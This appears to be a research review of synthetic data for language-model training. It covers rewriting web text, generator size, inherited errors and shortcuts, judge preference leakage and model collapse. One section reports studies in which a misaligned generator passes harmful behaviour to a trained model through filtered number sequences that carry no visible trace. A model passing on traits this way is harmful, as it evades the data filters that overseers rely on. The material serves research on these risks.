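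How much a corpus gains from rewriting seems to depend on what it lacks. Turning half of the FineWeb-HQ tokens into tutorials raised the score from 11.82 to 14.30. Doing the same with DCLM gave 13.69, slightly below DCLM alone. Combining tutorials made from DCLM with original FineWeb-HQ pages gave 14.77, higher than either combination within a single corpus. Some of that gain may come from using two sources of web text, which the comparison can't rule out because it didn't include a mixture of DCLM and FineWeb-HQ without synthetic text.

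Rewriting also made poor pages useful. A model trained only on pages with the lowest educational ratings scored 8.83. When tutorials made from those pages replaced half of FineWeb-HQ, the model scored 12.99, 1.17 points more than with FineWeb-HQ alone.

### What the benchmarks reward

A large part of these gains comes from one benchmark. The mixture with maths problems scored 53.81 on SQuAD, compared with 42.56 for DCLM. Since SQuAD is one of 12 benchmarks, this difference accounts for about 0.9 points of the mixture's 1.5-point lead in the average. The mixture scored lower than DCLM on two tests of common sense about everyday situations, with 7.68 against 9.25 on HellaSwag and 6.11 against 7.42 on PIQA.

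In SQuAD, the model gets a passage and a question, and much of the best synthetic text has a similar form. Niklaus and colleagues distinguish the general quality of pre-training data from how well its format matches the benchmarks. Copied test questions are a less likely explanation, because the synthetic text shared long word sequences with the benchmarks slightly less often than FineWeb-HQ did.

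These benchmarks measure breadth more than robustness. They cover many subjects and skills, but each question has one fixed wording, without typos, paraphrases or misleading shortcuts. A higher average therefore shows that the model knows more or can handle more kinds of task, but not that its answers would stay correct if the questions were reworded. The same applies to the benchmark averages that Su and colleagues report. Of the document-level experiments, only those of Lampinen and colleagues directly test one of the four abilities, the use of a learned fact in a new form.

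### Speed measured on human text

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, evaluated models by their loss on human text, which avoids question formats. They trained more than 1,000 models, with 100 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. The web text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and was not filtered for quality. Mistral 7B generated three kinds of synthetic text: clean paraphrases of web pages, conversational question–answer versions of them, and textbook chapters written from scratch on topics that occur in the archive. The test set covered 14 kinds of English text plus Wikipedia articles.

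Once the training sets were large, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text needed 5 to 10 times less data to reach the same loss as models trained on web text alone. Models trained only on rephrased text learned no faster than those trained on web text.

A speed-up of this size can correspond to a small difference in loss. Kang and colleagues fit the loss after D training tokens as L(D) = B/D^β + E, where E is the loss that remains however much data the model sees. Suppose, for illustration, that B = 1, β = 0.3 and E = 2, with D in billions. The loss is then 2.25 at 100 billion tokens, and reaching 2.15 takes about 540 billion. A data set that reaches 2.15 with only 100 billion tokens therefore counts as more than five times faster.

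The unfiltered baseline also makes the speed-up larger than it might be elsewhere. Kang and colleagues liken their clean paraphrases to aggressive filtering, and well-filtered pages have less noise left to remove. Consistent with this, Niklaus and colleagues found that DCLM gained nothing from tutorials made from its own pages.

The mixtures gave a lower loss than Common Crawl, even though Common Crawl had the widest vocabulary and its word frequencies were closest to those of the test set. Similarity to the test text therefore did not explain the mixtures' advantage. Kang and colleagues conclude that the best mixture balances variety against quality in a way that word counts do not capture.

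### Rephrased text against invented text

Textbook chapters did worse than paraphrases. A model trained only on chapters had a clearly higher loss than one trained on web text. A mixture with two thirds chapters was also worse than web text alone, and a mixture with one third chapters did better only after about 20 billion tokens. Kang and colleagues think this matches what the theory of model collapse predicts, although they trained only one generation of models.

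Their test puts textbooks at a disadvantage, however, because it leaves out code and mathematics, and advocates of synthetic textbooks expect benefits mainly in reasoning and coding. A model trained only on textbooks is also bound to have a higher loss on blogs and forum posts. In the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, stories that differed from what people write likewise raised the loss on human text.

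DatologyAI (2025), in *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*, compared invented and rephrased text on benchmarks instead. DatologyAI sells data curation, and the paper presents its own system for synthetic data, BeyondWeb. For the smaller comparisons, the company trained models with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens and averaged accuracy over 14 benchmarks:

| Training data | Accuracy |
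|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens of good web text, seen twice | 45.5% |
| Half-documents + continuations by Llama 3.1 8B | 46.2% |
| 20 billion tokens of web text, each seen once | 46.2% |
| Good web text + summaries of it by an 8-billion-parameter model | 46.7% |
| Good web text + Cosmopedia | 47.1% |
| Good web text + rewrites of ordinary web text | 48.6% |
| Good web text + rewrites of the same good text | 49.2% |
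| BeyondWeb | 50.4% |

Cosmopedia is a public set of textbooks, blog posts and stories that a larger generator, Mixtral 8x7B, wrote from scratch. Training on summaries of existing pages gave results within half a point of training on Cosmopedia. DatologyAI infers that text written from scratch helps largely because it contains more information per token, which is also true of summaries that take little compute to generate. In the tests by Niklaus and colleagues, Cosmopedia scored 10.33, against 13.01 for the mixture with summaries, but their Cosmopedia run apparently included no web text.

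Continuations matched the result for twice as much real text. This doesn't establish that they can make up for a data shortage, because Llama 3.1 was pre-trained on trillions of tokens and its continuations could bring in facts from outside the 10 billion tokens that the experiment allowed. DatologyAI points out this weakness.

BeyondWeb's main results are harder to assess. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained on 180 billion tokens, scored 63.7% with BeyondWeb, 61.1% with the best part of Nemotron-CC, and 56.6% with RedPajama, a lightly filtered web collection. DatologyAI has not released the data, so other teams cannot repeat the comparison. BeyondWeb also started from a selected part of DCLM, while one of its rivals rephrased plain RedPajama pages, so its lead reflects both better sources and better rewriting. Cosmopedia has only about 27 billion tokens, too few for these runs, so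 its texts had to be repeated. In the run with 1 trillion tokens, 40% of them synthetic, the model would have seen each text about 15 times.

The results for the simple prompts in the table are better evidence than the headline results, because DatologyAI reports them even though they do not favour its product. They support the same main conclusion as the work of Su and colleagues and Niklaus and colleagues, that text grounded in real pages is a cheaper and safer supplement than text from the generator's memory. All the invented text in these tests came from generators of 2023 and early 2024. A leading model of late 2026 would write far more accurate textbooks, though at a much higher price per token.

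### Why the mixtures need web text

Every team found that synthetic text worked best alongside real text. Niklaus and colleagues trained models on four of their formats with and without web pages:

| Format | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic, half web |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Frequently asked questions | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

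They attribute the difference mainly to common-sense benchmarks, where models trained on rewritten pages did poorly. For tutorials, though, about half of the difference again came from SQuAD, where the score rose from 33.88 to 45.49 when web pages were added. The maths format did almost as well without web text, so the need for web text varies a good deal by format.

The teams disagree about the best share of LLM-generated text. Kang and colleagues found that about 30% was best for clean paraphrases, and less than 5% for textbooks when both the model and the training set were small. Their finer search tested 20% and 50% but nothing in between, so the 30% figure is partly an interpolation. A separate comparison, in which one third did about as well as two thirds, supports it. Niklaus and colleagues tested shares from 10% to 90% and averaged the scores of their four best formats. The average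 rose from 15.1 at 10% to 16.4 at 50%, and was between 16.7 and 16.8 at higher shares up to 90%.

The two results probably differ mostly because they use different measures. A model needs a lot of human text to predict human text well, while the synthetic half supplies question formats that help on the benchmarks. The right figure to use depends on whether the goal is to predict human text or to do well on the benchmarks.

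### How large the generator has to be

A larger generator costs more per token, and pre-training corpora need hundreds of billions of tokens. The three teams agree that most rephrasing doesn't need a very large generator, but they disagree about what size is enough. All three trained models with about 1 billion parameters, and Niklaus and colleagues also tried other sizes.

| Study | Generators compared | Measure | Size beyond which gains mostly stopped |
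|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Llama 3 with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters | Loss on human text | 8 billion |
| DatologyAI | Several sizes up to 8 billion | Benchmarks | 3 billion |
| Niklaus and colleagues | Gemma 3 with 0.27 to 27 billion | Benchmarks | 1 billion |

In Kang and colleagues' tests, paraphrases by the 70-billion-parameter Llama gave worse results than those by the 8-billion-parameter one, while the two models' question–answer versions were about equally good. The team behind REWIRE, a set of 400 billion synthetic tokens, had used Llama 3.3 70B, arguing that rewriting poor pages takes a large model.

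The prompt accounts for some of the disagreement. REWIRE prompts the generator to plan as an expert before it writes. Niklaus and colleagues found that with this prompt, the score rose from 13.73 with a 1-billion-parameter generator to 14.58 with 4 billion, then stopped rising. Simpler prompts needed smaller generators. Generators also improve from year to year, so a small Gemma 3 model from 2025 may rephrase as well as a somewhat larger Llama 3 model from 2024.

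The 1-billion threshold is less firm than the average suggests. The next table gives results from the maths prompt for the 1.2-billion-parameter trained model. GSM8K is a benchmark of school maths problems.

| Generator | Average | SQuAD | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 billion | 13.80 | 44.42 | 10.60 |
| 1 billion | 15.31 | 53.81 | 12.36 |
| 4 billion | 15.06 | 46.03 | 13.51 |
| 12 billion | 14.68 | 43.39 | 13.96 |
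| 27 billion | 14.76 | 42.08 | 14.30 |

The 1-billion-parameter generator gives the best average result only because of SQuAD. The 27-billion-parameter generator is slightly ahead on the mean of the other 11 benchmarks, and GSM8K scores improve with every increase in generator size. Larger generators may well write more correct solutions, which would help a model learn mathematics. Rephrasing generally requires little knowledge from the generator because the source text already contains the facts. By contrast, the generator had to supply knowledge itself in the part-of-speech tagging experiments of Lago and colleagues, where larger generators produced clearly better training data.

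### Variety against correctness

Niklaus and colleagues also compared generators from six model families, each with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. SmolLM2 produced the best training data, with an average score of 16.55 over the four best formats. It is an open model from Hugging Face, where most of the team works. The other five families scored between 14.49 and 15.54, with Qwen 3 last.

This was surprising, because Qwen 3 followed the instructions better. In 10,000 maths texts from each generator, 78.9% of Qwen 3's equations were correct, compared with 57.3% of SmolLM2's, and 23% of SmolLM2's texts contained no digits. But 7,619 of Qwen 3's texts began with the same ten characters, and the model used only 40 different openings, compared with SmolLM2's 1,897. Niklaus and colleagues call this repetition template collapse and conclude that variety matters more than following the format.

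The other four generators make this explanation less convincing. Gemma 3 had 1,857 different openings, nearly as many as SmolLM2, but scored only 14.72. Falcon 3 had 476 but came second with 15.54. Across all the data the team examined, uniform formatting correlated only weakly with lower scores (−0.29). Another explanation the team gives is that SmolLM2's developers had trained it on rewriting tasks, so it may preserve more of the original page.

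Based on these results, the team used SmolLM2 to build FinePhrase, a public set of 486 billion tokens in the four formats. This took about 14,700 GPU-hours, compared with roughly 352,000 for REWIRE. The mixture with FinePhrase's tables scored 17.18, 3.41 points above DCLM, though it again did worse on common sense. The team also trained models with 0.5 to 6.2 billion parameters, using three random starting points and three orderings of the data at each size. Adding tables to FineWeb-HQ raised the score by 4.7 to 5.2 points at every size, while the scores for a given size and data set had a standard deviation of less than 0.5. Chance in training therefore cannot explain the gain, but the repeated runs used the same 12 benchmarks, so their scores are also biased towards question formats.

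## Errors and habits passed from the generator to the trained model

Even a single round of training on synthetic text can unintentionally pass the generator's factual errors, shortcuts and fixed formats to the trained model. It can also pass on some tendencies that leave no visible trace in the text.

### Factual errors and the filters that miss them

A generator writes false sentences as fluently as true ones, and the training loss does not distinguish between them. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, warns that invented facts can pass into the trained model unless someone filters them out. The survey cites no experiment for this, but in work by Sun and colleagues, models readily learned false statements, such as that ripe bananas are vermilion.

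The usual remedy is to have another model check the text. For example, the survey suggests distrusting a sentence from GPT-3.5 if GPT-4 gives it a very low probability. This works only where the two models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a question wrongly. Among 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models on a second collection, where most questions had ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

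Suppose a generator answers 100 four-option questions and gets 20 wrong. A filter model answers them too, and keeps an example only if the two answers match. The filter model is right on 70 of the generator's 80 correct answers and wrong on 10 of its 20 errors. What remains then depends on how often the two models' wrong answers match:

| Wrong answers that match | Wrong examples kept | Share of kept examples that are wrong |
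|---|---|---|
| 33%, as by chance | 3.3 | 4.5% |
| 60%, the average pair | 6.0 | 7.9% |
| 97%, two related Llama models | 9.7 | 12.2% |

Using a filter model from another company helps, but only to a limited extent. In the second collection, coming from the same company raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. Most of the agreement above chance therefore also exists between unrelated models. Agreement was also higher when both models were more accurate. Some of it may come from questions with a faulty official answer, since good models would then agree on a correct option that is marked wrong.

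Kim and colleagues also used individual models to grade the others. Each grader overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked shared errors as correct. It underestimated the accuracy of stronger models, so a weak model used to filter training data also discards correct answers to questions it would have got wrong.

If the trained model also comes from the same family, the error is even harder to notice. The trained model probably gives the wrong answer a high probability before it has seen the example, so the loss is low. On a data map, a mislabelled example usually looks hard to learn, but an error that all three models share would look like an easy, correct example.

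### Shortcuts that come with correct labels

Checking labels doesn't reveal shortcuts. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B the instructions that crowd workers followed to write SNLI. For each premise, the generator wrote one hypothesis that had to be true, one that might be true and one that had to be false. They trained BERT to predict the label from the hypothesis alone, which is possible only if words or phrases in the hypothesis give the label away. BERT scored 72% on SNLI and 86–96% on the generated sets, compared with 33% for guessing.

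The researchers read 300 pairs from each source and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's. But GPT-4 often repeated the same contradictions. "Swimming in a pool" appeared more than 10,000 times in the training set it generated, and 92% of the hypotheses that contained "swimming" were contradictions. Mistral did the same with "sitting on a bench". A simple classifier using only ten words exceeded 60% accuracy on every generated set, while on SNLI it barely did better than always choosing the most common label.

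Using several generators would probably not remove the shortcuts, because classifiers trained on one generator's hypotheses did much better on hypotheses from another generator than on those in SNLI. All the generators received the same prompt, which may account for some of the shared words. For example, "there" was a strong sign of entailment in the GPT-4 and Mistral sets but not in SNLI, and Proebsting and Poliak suspect that the generators copied it from an example in the prompt. Proebsting and Poliak did not filter the output. They measured the shortcuts in the data but did not test whether a model trained on both premises and hypotheses would rely on them.

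If an engineer generates text for only one label, a classifier can learn to predict that label from the generator's overall style. *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (2024) describes this risk for classifiers that pick out claims worth checking. If all the claims not worth checking are synthetic, the classifier may learn to separate synthetic text from human text instead. Counterfactual edits avoid this problem only when the generator writes them for every label.

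### A test of the word-overlap shortcut

*Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (Zhang and Pavlick, 2025) tests whether synthetic data make a model rely more on a shortcut that its generator may share. The shortcut is word overlap in natural language inference, where a model answers "entailment" because every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. The HANS dataset contains pairs for which this gives the wrong answer. An invented example is the premise "The critic thanked the director" with the hypothesis "The director thanked the critic".

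The experiment had three steps:

1. Fine-tune Llama 2 7B as a classifier on 0, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, 100,000 or all 391,722 of the available training examples from MNLI.
2. Fine-tune another copy of Llama 2 7B on MNLI to write a premise and a hypothesis for a given label, and have it generate about 1.8 million pairs.
3. Continue training each classifier on 18,020, 36,040 or 73,080 further pairs, with equal numbers for each label.

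The additional pairs were original MNLI pairs, a random sample of the synthetic ones, or a deliberately biased synthetic sample. In the biased sample, every entailment pair had complete word overlap and no other pair did. Zhang and Pavlick expected ordinary synthetic pairs to raise accuracy on MNLI and lower it on HANS.

The generator did produce more overlap than the human data contained:

| Label | Synthetic pairs with complete overlap | MNLI pairs with complete overlap |
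|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 3.85% | 1.64% |
| Neutral | 0.12% | 0.05% |
| Contradiction | 0.24% | 0.13% |

Complete overlap was 2.4 times as common among synthetic entailment pairs as among MNLI ones, but it was also about twice as common under the other two labels. The shortcut was therefore hardly more reliable in the synthetic data. In a balanced training set, "entailment" would be the right answer for about 91% of the overlapping synthetic pairs and 90% of the overlapping MNLI pairs.

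Further training on synthetic pairs improved the weaker classifiers on MNLI, and with enough pairs the gain matched that from original data. Classifiers that had already seen most of MNLI improved little with either kind of data. On HANS, the predicted pattern appeared clearly only for the classifier that started from 20,000 examples. The classifier that started from all 391,722 also lost a fair amount of accuracy, but the loss did not grow steadily with training, and Zhang and Pavlick treat it as inconclusive. In most settings, original data raised accuracy on HANS more than synthetic data did, or lowered it less. The biased sample gave the worst results in almost every test, and accuracy on the hardest part of HANS, overlapping pairs without entailment, fell towards zero.

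The biased sample shows that the experiment could detect a shortcut when the data contained an extreme one, but the experiment may not have been sensitive enough to detect a strengthening as slight as 90% to 91%. The null result may therefore reflect how closely this generator copied MNLI more than any resistance in the classifier.

The result also covers only one shortcut and one model of modest size. Zhang and Pavlick had fine-tuned their generator on hundreds of thousands of human examples, so it reproduced the human data's bias at about the same strength. Proebsting and Poliak's generators worked from a prompt and added new biases, such as the swimming pools, which HANS would not reveal, so an engineer who prompts a generator can't rely on the null result. A more dependable finding is that adding human examples usually improved performance on HANS more than adding the same number of synthetic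 ones.

### Fixed formats and a recognisable style

Zhang and Pavlick also cite a 2024 experiment on the uniform format of synthetic text. The researchers continued pre-training a two-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens, 2% of them question–answer pairs from GPT-4. The pairs used words such as "question", "answer" and "summary" unusually often. The model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 25.5 to 32.7. But after fine-tuning for chat, it scored 24.0 on the stricter measure in FollowBench, which tests instructions with several constraints, while a chat model built without the extra pre-training scored 27.6. The researchers attributed the lower score to overfitting to the repeated patterns.

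This comparison does not isolate the effect of the synthetic tokens, because the other model had missed all 300 billion tokens, not only the synthetic ones. Training the model to forget the patterns gives stronger evidence that they lowered its FollowBench score. Doing so with only a billion tokens of the pairs brought the score back to 27.9 and kept most of the benchmark gain. Training on a further 300 billion tokens of ordinary text raised the score only to 25.2.

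Niklaus and colleagues later found a weak link between uniform formatting and lower scores, but benchmarks with fixed question formats would not show whether a model had become worse at following unusual instructions.

Fine-tuning also passes on style. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. A BERT classifier given only the trained models' answers correctly identified which of the three generators their training data came from 82.4% of the time.

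This style can then inflate a model's scores. Li and colleagues used the three generators as judges that chose the better of two answers. For each judge in a pair, they calculated how much more often it chose the model trained on its own answers than the two judges did on average. If GPT-4o chose the model trained on its answers in 60% of comparisons and Gemini chose that model in 40%, the average would be 50% and GPT-4o's excess would be 20% of that average. The leakage score is the mean of the two judges' excesses. For GPT-4o and Gemini, it was 23.6% with Mistral as the trained model and 27.9% with Qwen. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero, perhaps because these two judges choose answers in similar styles.

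The bias grew with the share of synthetic data and with how closely related the generator and judge were. When Li and colleagues replaced the judges with other models from the same series as the generators, the bias score fell from 23.6% to 8.9%. With judges from older series of the same families, it fell to 2.8%. Rewriting the answers to remove their style roughly halved the score for GPT and Gemini, from 17.5% to 9.0%. When asked directly, the judges could not reliably recognise answers from models trained on their text. An engineer who uses the same model to generate training data and judge the results may therefore mistake an inherited style for better answers.

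### Traits carried by strings of numbers

Shortcuts and style are visible in the generated text, but a generator can also pass on traits unrelated to what it writes, as Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They first reported the effect in July 2025, under the title *Subliminal Learning*.

Researchers instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls, and then had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed every output that contained anything except numbers in the right format, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining sequences for ten epochs, without the instruction about owls. When asked for its favourite animal in 50 different ways, the original model named the owl 12% of the time, compared with more than 60% for the fine-tuned model.

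The same happened for all ten animals and trees in the main experiment. Numbers from a generator without the instruction, or from one with a different favourite, had no such effect.

Harmful behaviour passed to the trained model in the same way. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure computer code, which makes a model give harmful answers to ordinary questions. They then had the model write number sequences and removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A copy of GPT-4.1 trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to neutral questions about 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for copies trained on numbers from harmless generators.

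Training on worked solutions to school mathematics problems had a similar effect, and about 8% of the model's answers were harmful. The filter kept only solutions with correct answers and no sign of ill intent, which removed 56% of the harmful generator's output. Filtering for correctness works reasonably well against bad labels, but it evidently does not prevent this effect.

Transmission depends on the generator and the trained model sharing an initial model. Number sequences did not reliably pass a preference between GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen 2.5 7B in either direction. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were exceptions, passing preferences to each other, and they reportedly share an initial model. Putting the number sequences into the prompt, with no fine-tuning, had no effect. These results suggest that the numbers did not contain a coded reference to owls, since other models should have been able to pick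 one up.

Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem that explains this dependence. The core of the argument is easiest to follow with squared error as the loss. Let θ₀ be the parameters from which both models start, and suppose the generator acquired its trait through one small training step, Δ_G. To a first approximation, its output on any input x changes by JΔ_G, where J holds the derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters at θ₀. A model that starts from θ₀ and takes one gradient step towards the new output moves by

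Δ_T = ηJᵀJΔ_G,

where η is the step size. The inner product of Δ_T and Δ_G is η‖JΔ_G‖², which is never negative. The trained model therefore moves in the generator's direction or, in rare cases, at right angles to it, even if x is a request for random numbers. With a different starting point, the difference between the two outputs no longer reflects Δ_G alone and the guarantee disappears. The theorem covers one small step, whereas the experiments used ten epochs of training on sampled text.

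Several groups have since looked for the mechanism. Zur, Loftus and colleagues found that some tokens are entangled, so that raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of "087". Numbers from the owl generator would then contain slightly more tokens entangled with "owl", and learning to produce them would make "owl" more likely too. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* traces the effect in two open models to a single vector that the trained model learns to add to its internal activations. This vector points in about the same direction as one that imitates the effect of the instruction given to the generator.

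The strength of the effect varies widely. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* tested a preference for one answer letter in multiple-choice questions. The preference transferred in seven of eight models, but the shift ranged from less than 0.2 points to about 10 points.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. LoRA fine-tuning keeps a weight matrix W₀ fixed and learns only a correction, (α/r)BA, whose rank r limits how complex the correction can be. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on numbers from a generator that favoured wolves. Before this training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After LoRA training, it did so in 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The preference did not transfer with full fine-tuning.

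The title is too strong, however. Later runs with the same Qwen model used far more data and a learning rate chosen separately for each rank. The trait was passed on in these runs at every rank, and under full fine-tuning with up to a million examples.

The sensitivity to context that Nief and colleagues found is a more serious limit. Their rank-32 model mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time when tested with the same system prompt (the standing instruction before a conversation) as in training, but only 12.9% of the time with an empty system prompt. A test under one prompt could therefore miss a trait that appears under another.

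This kind of transmission is unlikely in most of the pre-training experiments with rewritten web pages, because the generator and the trained model came from different families. It matters most when a company trains a new model on the output of another model with the same base. Using an unrelated generator removes most of this risk and makes shared factual errors somewhat less common.

### When generated text corrects human data

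Human data have biases too, and Zhang and Pavlick suggest that a generator's knowledge of the world could sometimes make synthetic data less biased, though they did not test this. But Proebsting and Poliak found similar gender stereotypes in the human-written SNLI dataset and in LLM-generated versions of it. In both, words for men were linked to violence, work and physical activity.

The clearest correction comes from *WANLI* (Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022), which used a data map to find the most ambiguous quarter of MNLI, where counterexamples to shortcuts tend to occur. For each of these examples, the researchers found four similar ones with the same label and asked GPT-3 to write new pairs following the same pattern. They kept the half of the output on which a classifier's predictions had varied most during training. Crowd workers then labelled the pairs without assuming the intended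 label was correct, and revised or discarded the bad ones.

The resulting set had 107,885 examples, of which people had revised only 3.5%. RoBERTa-large did better on all eight out-of-distribution test sets when trained on it than when trained on MNLI, which is four times as large. The gain was 11% on HANS and 9% on Adversarial NLI, a set that people wrote to fool models. The new set also contained fewer of the known spurious correlations than MNLI.

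GPT-3's broad knowledge probably helped, since it could apply a pattern of reasoning to new subjects. One MNLI example contrasted a 5% chance that a part is free of defects with a 95% chance that it has one, and GPT-3 used the same pattern to write a pair about vacant and occupied seats. But Liu and colleagues stress that a generator can copy such a pattern without understanding the task. They used a data map to choose which patterns to copy, and people supplied the labels, so much of the correction came from outside the generator.

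## Repeated training on model output

Language models often produce training text for later models. People publish a model's output, engineers collect it from the web, and the next model learns from it. The first model is fitted to some initial data, and each later generation is fitted to text sampled from the one before. An error too small to notice in single-round tests, such as those by Kang and colleagues, can grow over many generations.

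### How the error grows in the simplest case

Suppose the human data are numbers with variance σ² and an unknown mean, and a "model" is only an estimate of that mean. The first model is the average of n human numbers, so its error has variance σ²/n. It then generates n new numbers with variance σ² around its estimate, and the second model is the average of those. The new average differs from the old one by an independent random error, also with variance σ²/n. The variances of independent errors add, so after t generations the error has variance tσ²/n.

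Now suppose engineers keep every earlier batch and train on the whole pool. In generation t, the new batch makes up 1/t of the pool, so its random error is scaled by 1/t and adds σ²/(nt²) to the variance. The total variance is (σ²/n)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²), which never exceeds (π²/6)(σ²/n), or about 1.64σ²/n.

The table adds two cases. In one, each generation is trained only on synthetic data, but on as much of it as the pool would contain. In the other, all the data are human. The table gives errors as multiples of σ²/n.

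| Training data for generation t | Formula | After 10 generations | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n samples from the last model | t | 10 | 100 |
| tn samples from the last model | Σ 1/i | 2.93 | 5.19 |
| All earlier data + n samples from the last model | Σ 1/i² | 1.55 | 1.63 |
| tn human samples | 1/t | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Keeping the old data stops the error from growing without limit. But after ten generations the error variance is still about 15 times what the same amount of human data would give. Much of the dispute over model collapse is about whether to compare the error with unlimited growth or with the error from training on human data.

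### Why rare content goes first

In the example, the variance was known. If each generation has to estimate the variance too, the spread of the data shrinks towards zero. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) found that this takes roughly n generations when each generation has n samples. With a million samples, that is about a million generations, far more than any developer will train.

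Rare words disappear much sooner than common ones. Suresh and colleagues found that the time to forget a word grows about linearly with the number of times it occurred in the original corpus. A word expected to appear once in a sample has a 37% chance of not appearing at all, and if it doesn't, a model that only counts words can never produce it again. A neural language model still can, because it gives some probability even to words missing from its training data. Even so, random sampling puts a word that occurs five times at risk long before one that occurs five million times.

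### The Nature experiment

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) brought the problem to wide attention. The paper distinguishes early collapse, in which a model loses the tails (rare content) of the original data, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies far less. It attributes collapse to finite samples, models too simple to represent the data, and imperfect training.

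For their language experiment, Shumailov et al. fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia text. This lowered its mean perplexity from 115 to 34. The model then continued every 64-token block of the training set by another 64 tokens. They trained the next model on these continuations, which formed a synthetic set of the same size as the original, and repeated the process.

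Later generations trained without any of the original text still learned part of the task but lost "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This is probably the size of the increase in perplexity, since the first model's perplexity was already 34. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, for ten epochs instead of five, performance fell only slightly.

Later generations mostly produced text to which the first model assigned higher probability, but also a growing number of sequences that the first model would almost never have produced. Repeated training therefore removed rare human wording and introduced rare errors. One prompt was about medieval church towers, and by generation 5 the continuation was about something translated into more than 100 languages. The first model was small and its continuation was already poor, describing an 18th-century church as dating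 from the late 19th century, so quality had little room to fall.

The team generated text with beam search, which probably made the loss worse. Beam search keeps the few most probable continuations at each step, so it removes more of the unlikely wording than the sampling settings engineers normally use for synthetic text.

The theory in the article also relies on the strong assumption that each generation trains only on the newest model's output. Shumailov and colleagues write the next generation's data as a mixture, with a share α from the newest model, β from the previous generation's data and γ from the original human data, and their proofs set β and γ to zero. (The article first printed this condition as α = γ = 0, which the team corrected in its *Author Correction* (2025).) Under this assumption, they prove that a Gaussian model's variance falls to zero with probability 1.

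### Keeping the old data

Developers do not usually discard their old training data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, presumably adding both human and synthetic text. They therefore compared models trained only on the previous model's output with models trained on that output plus all earlier data.

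"Is Model Collapse Inevitable?" (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) trained small GPT-2 and Llama 2 models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on 470 million tokens of children's stories. Each model then generated a new dataset of the same size, and the next model was trained from scratch on either that dataset alone or all the data so far, including the original stories. Replacing the earlier data raised the loss on test stories at every model size and sampling temperature, and the loss rose faster at temperature 0.3 than at 1.0. When the earlier data was kept, the loss stayed level or fell.

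Accumulation also gives later models more data and more training steps. To control for this, the team trained models on purely synthetic sets as large as the accumulated pool (second row of the table above). The loss still rose, though more slowly, so the original stories contributed something that more synthetic text did not. However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment began with simple, uniform text and could not show how much of the variety in human writing survives.

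For linear regression, Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove the same pattern as for estimating a mean: the error grows linearly under replacement and stays below a fixed limit under accumulation. It grows logarithmically if the training data are purely synthetic but increase at the same rate as the accumulated pool. Ott (2025) proves in the master's thesis *Context Collapse* that such simple models collapse unless the data grow fast enough or are retained. When estimating a mean, the data must grow faster than the pool. If generation t drew t²n samples, the errors would add up to the same total as under accumulation, even with no human data after the first generation.

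Accumulation worked less well for image generators. When the team trained them on photographs of faces, keeping the old data slowed the rise in error but did not stop it. Later models still produced faces that varied in major features such as gender, but they no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses. The team also cites earlier work by Martínez and colleagues, in which a different image model trained on a much smaller data set deteriorated quickly despite accumulation.

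### Strong model collapse

Dohmatob and colleagues (2025) made the opposing case, which they called "strong model collapse". *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as the claim that collapse can persist as long as the synthetic share of the training data does not shrink towards zero. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, August 2026) likewise reports that even a small synthetic share can cause collapse, and that larger models tend to amplify it.

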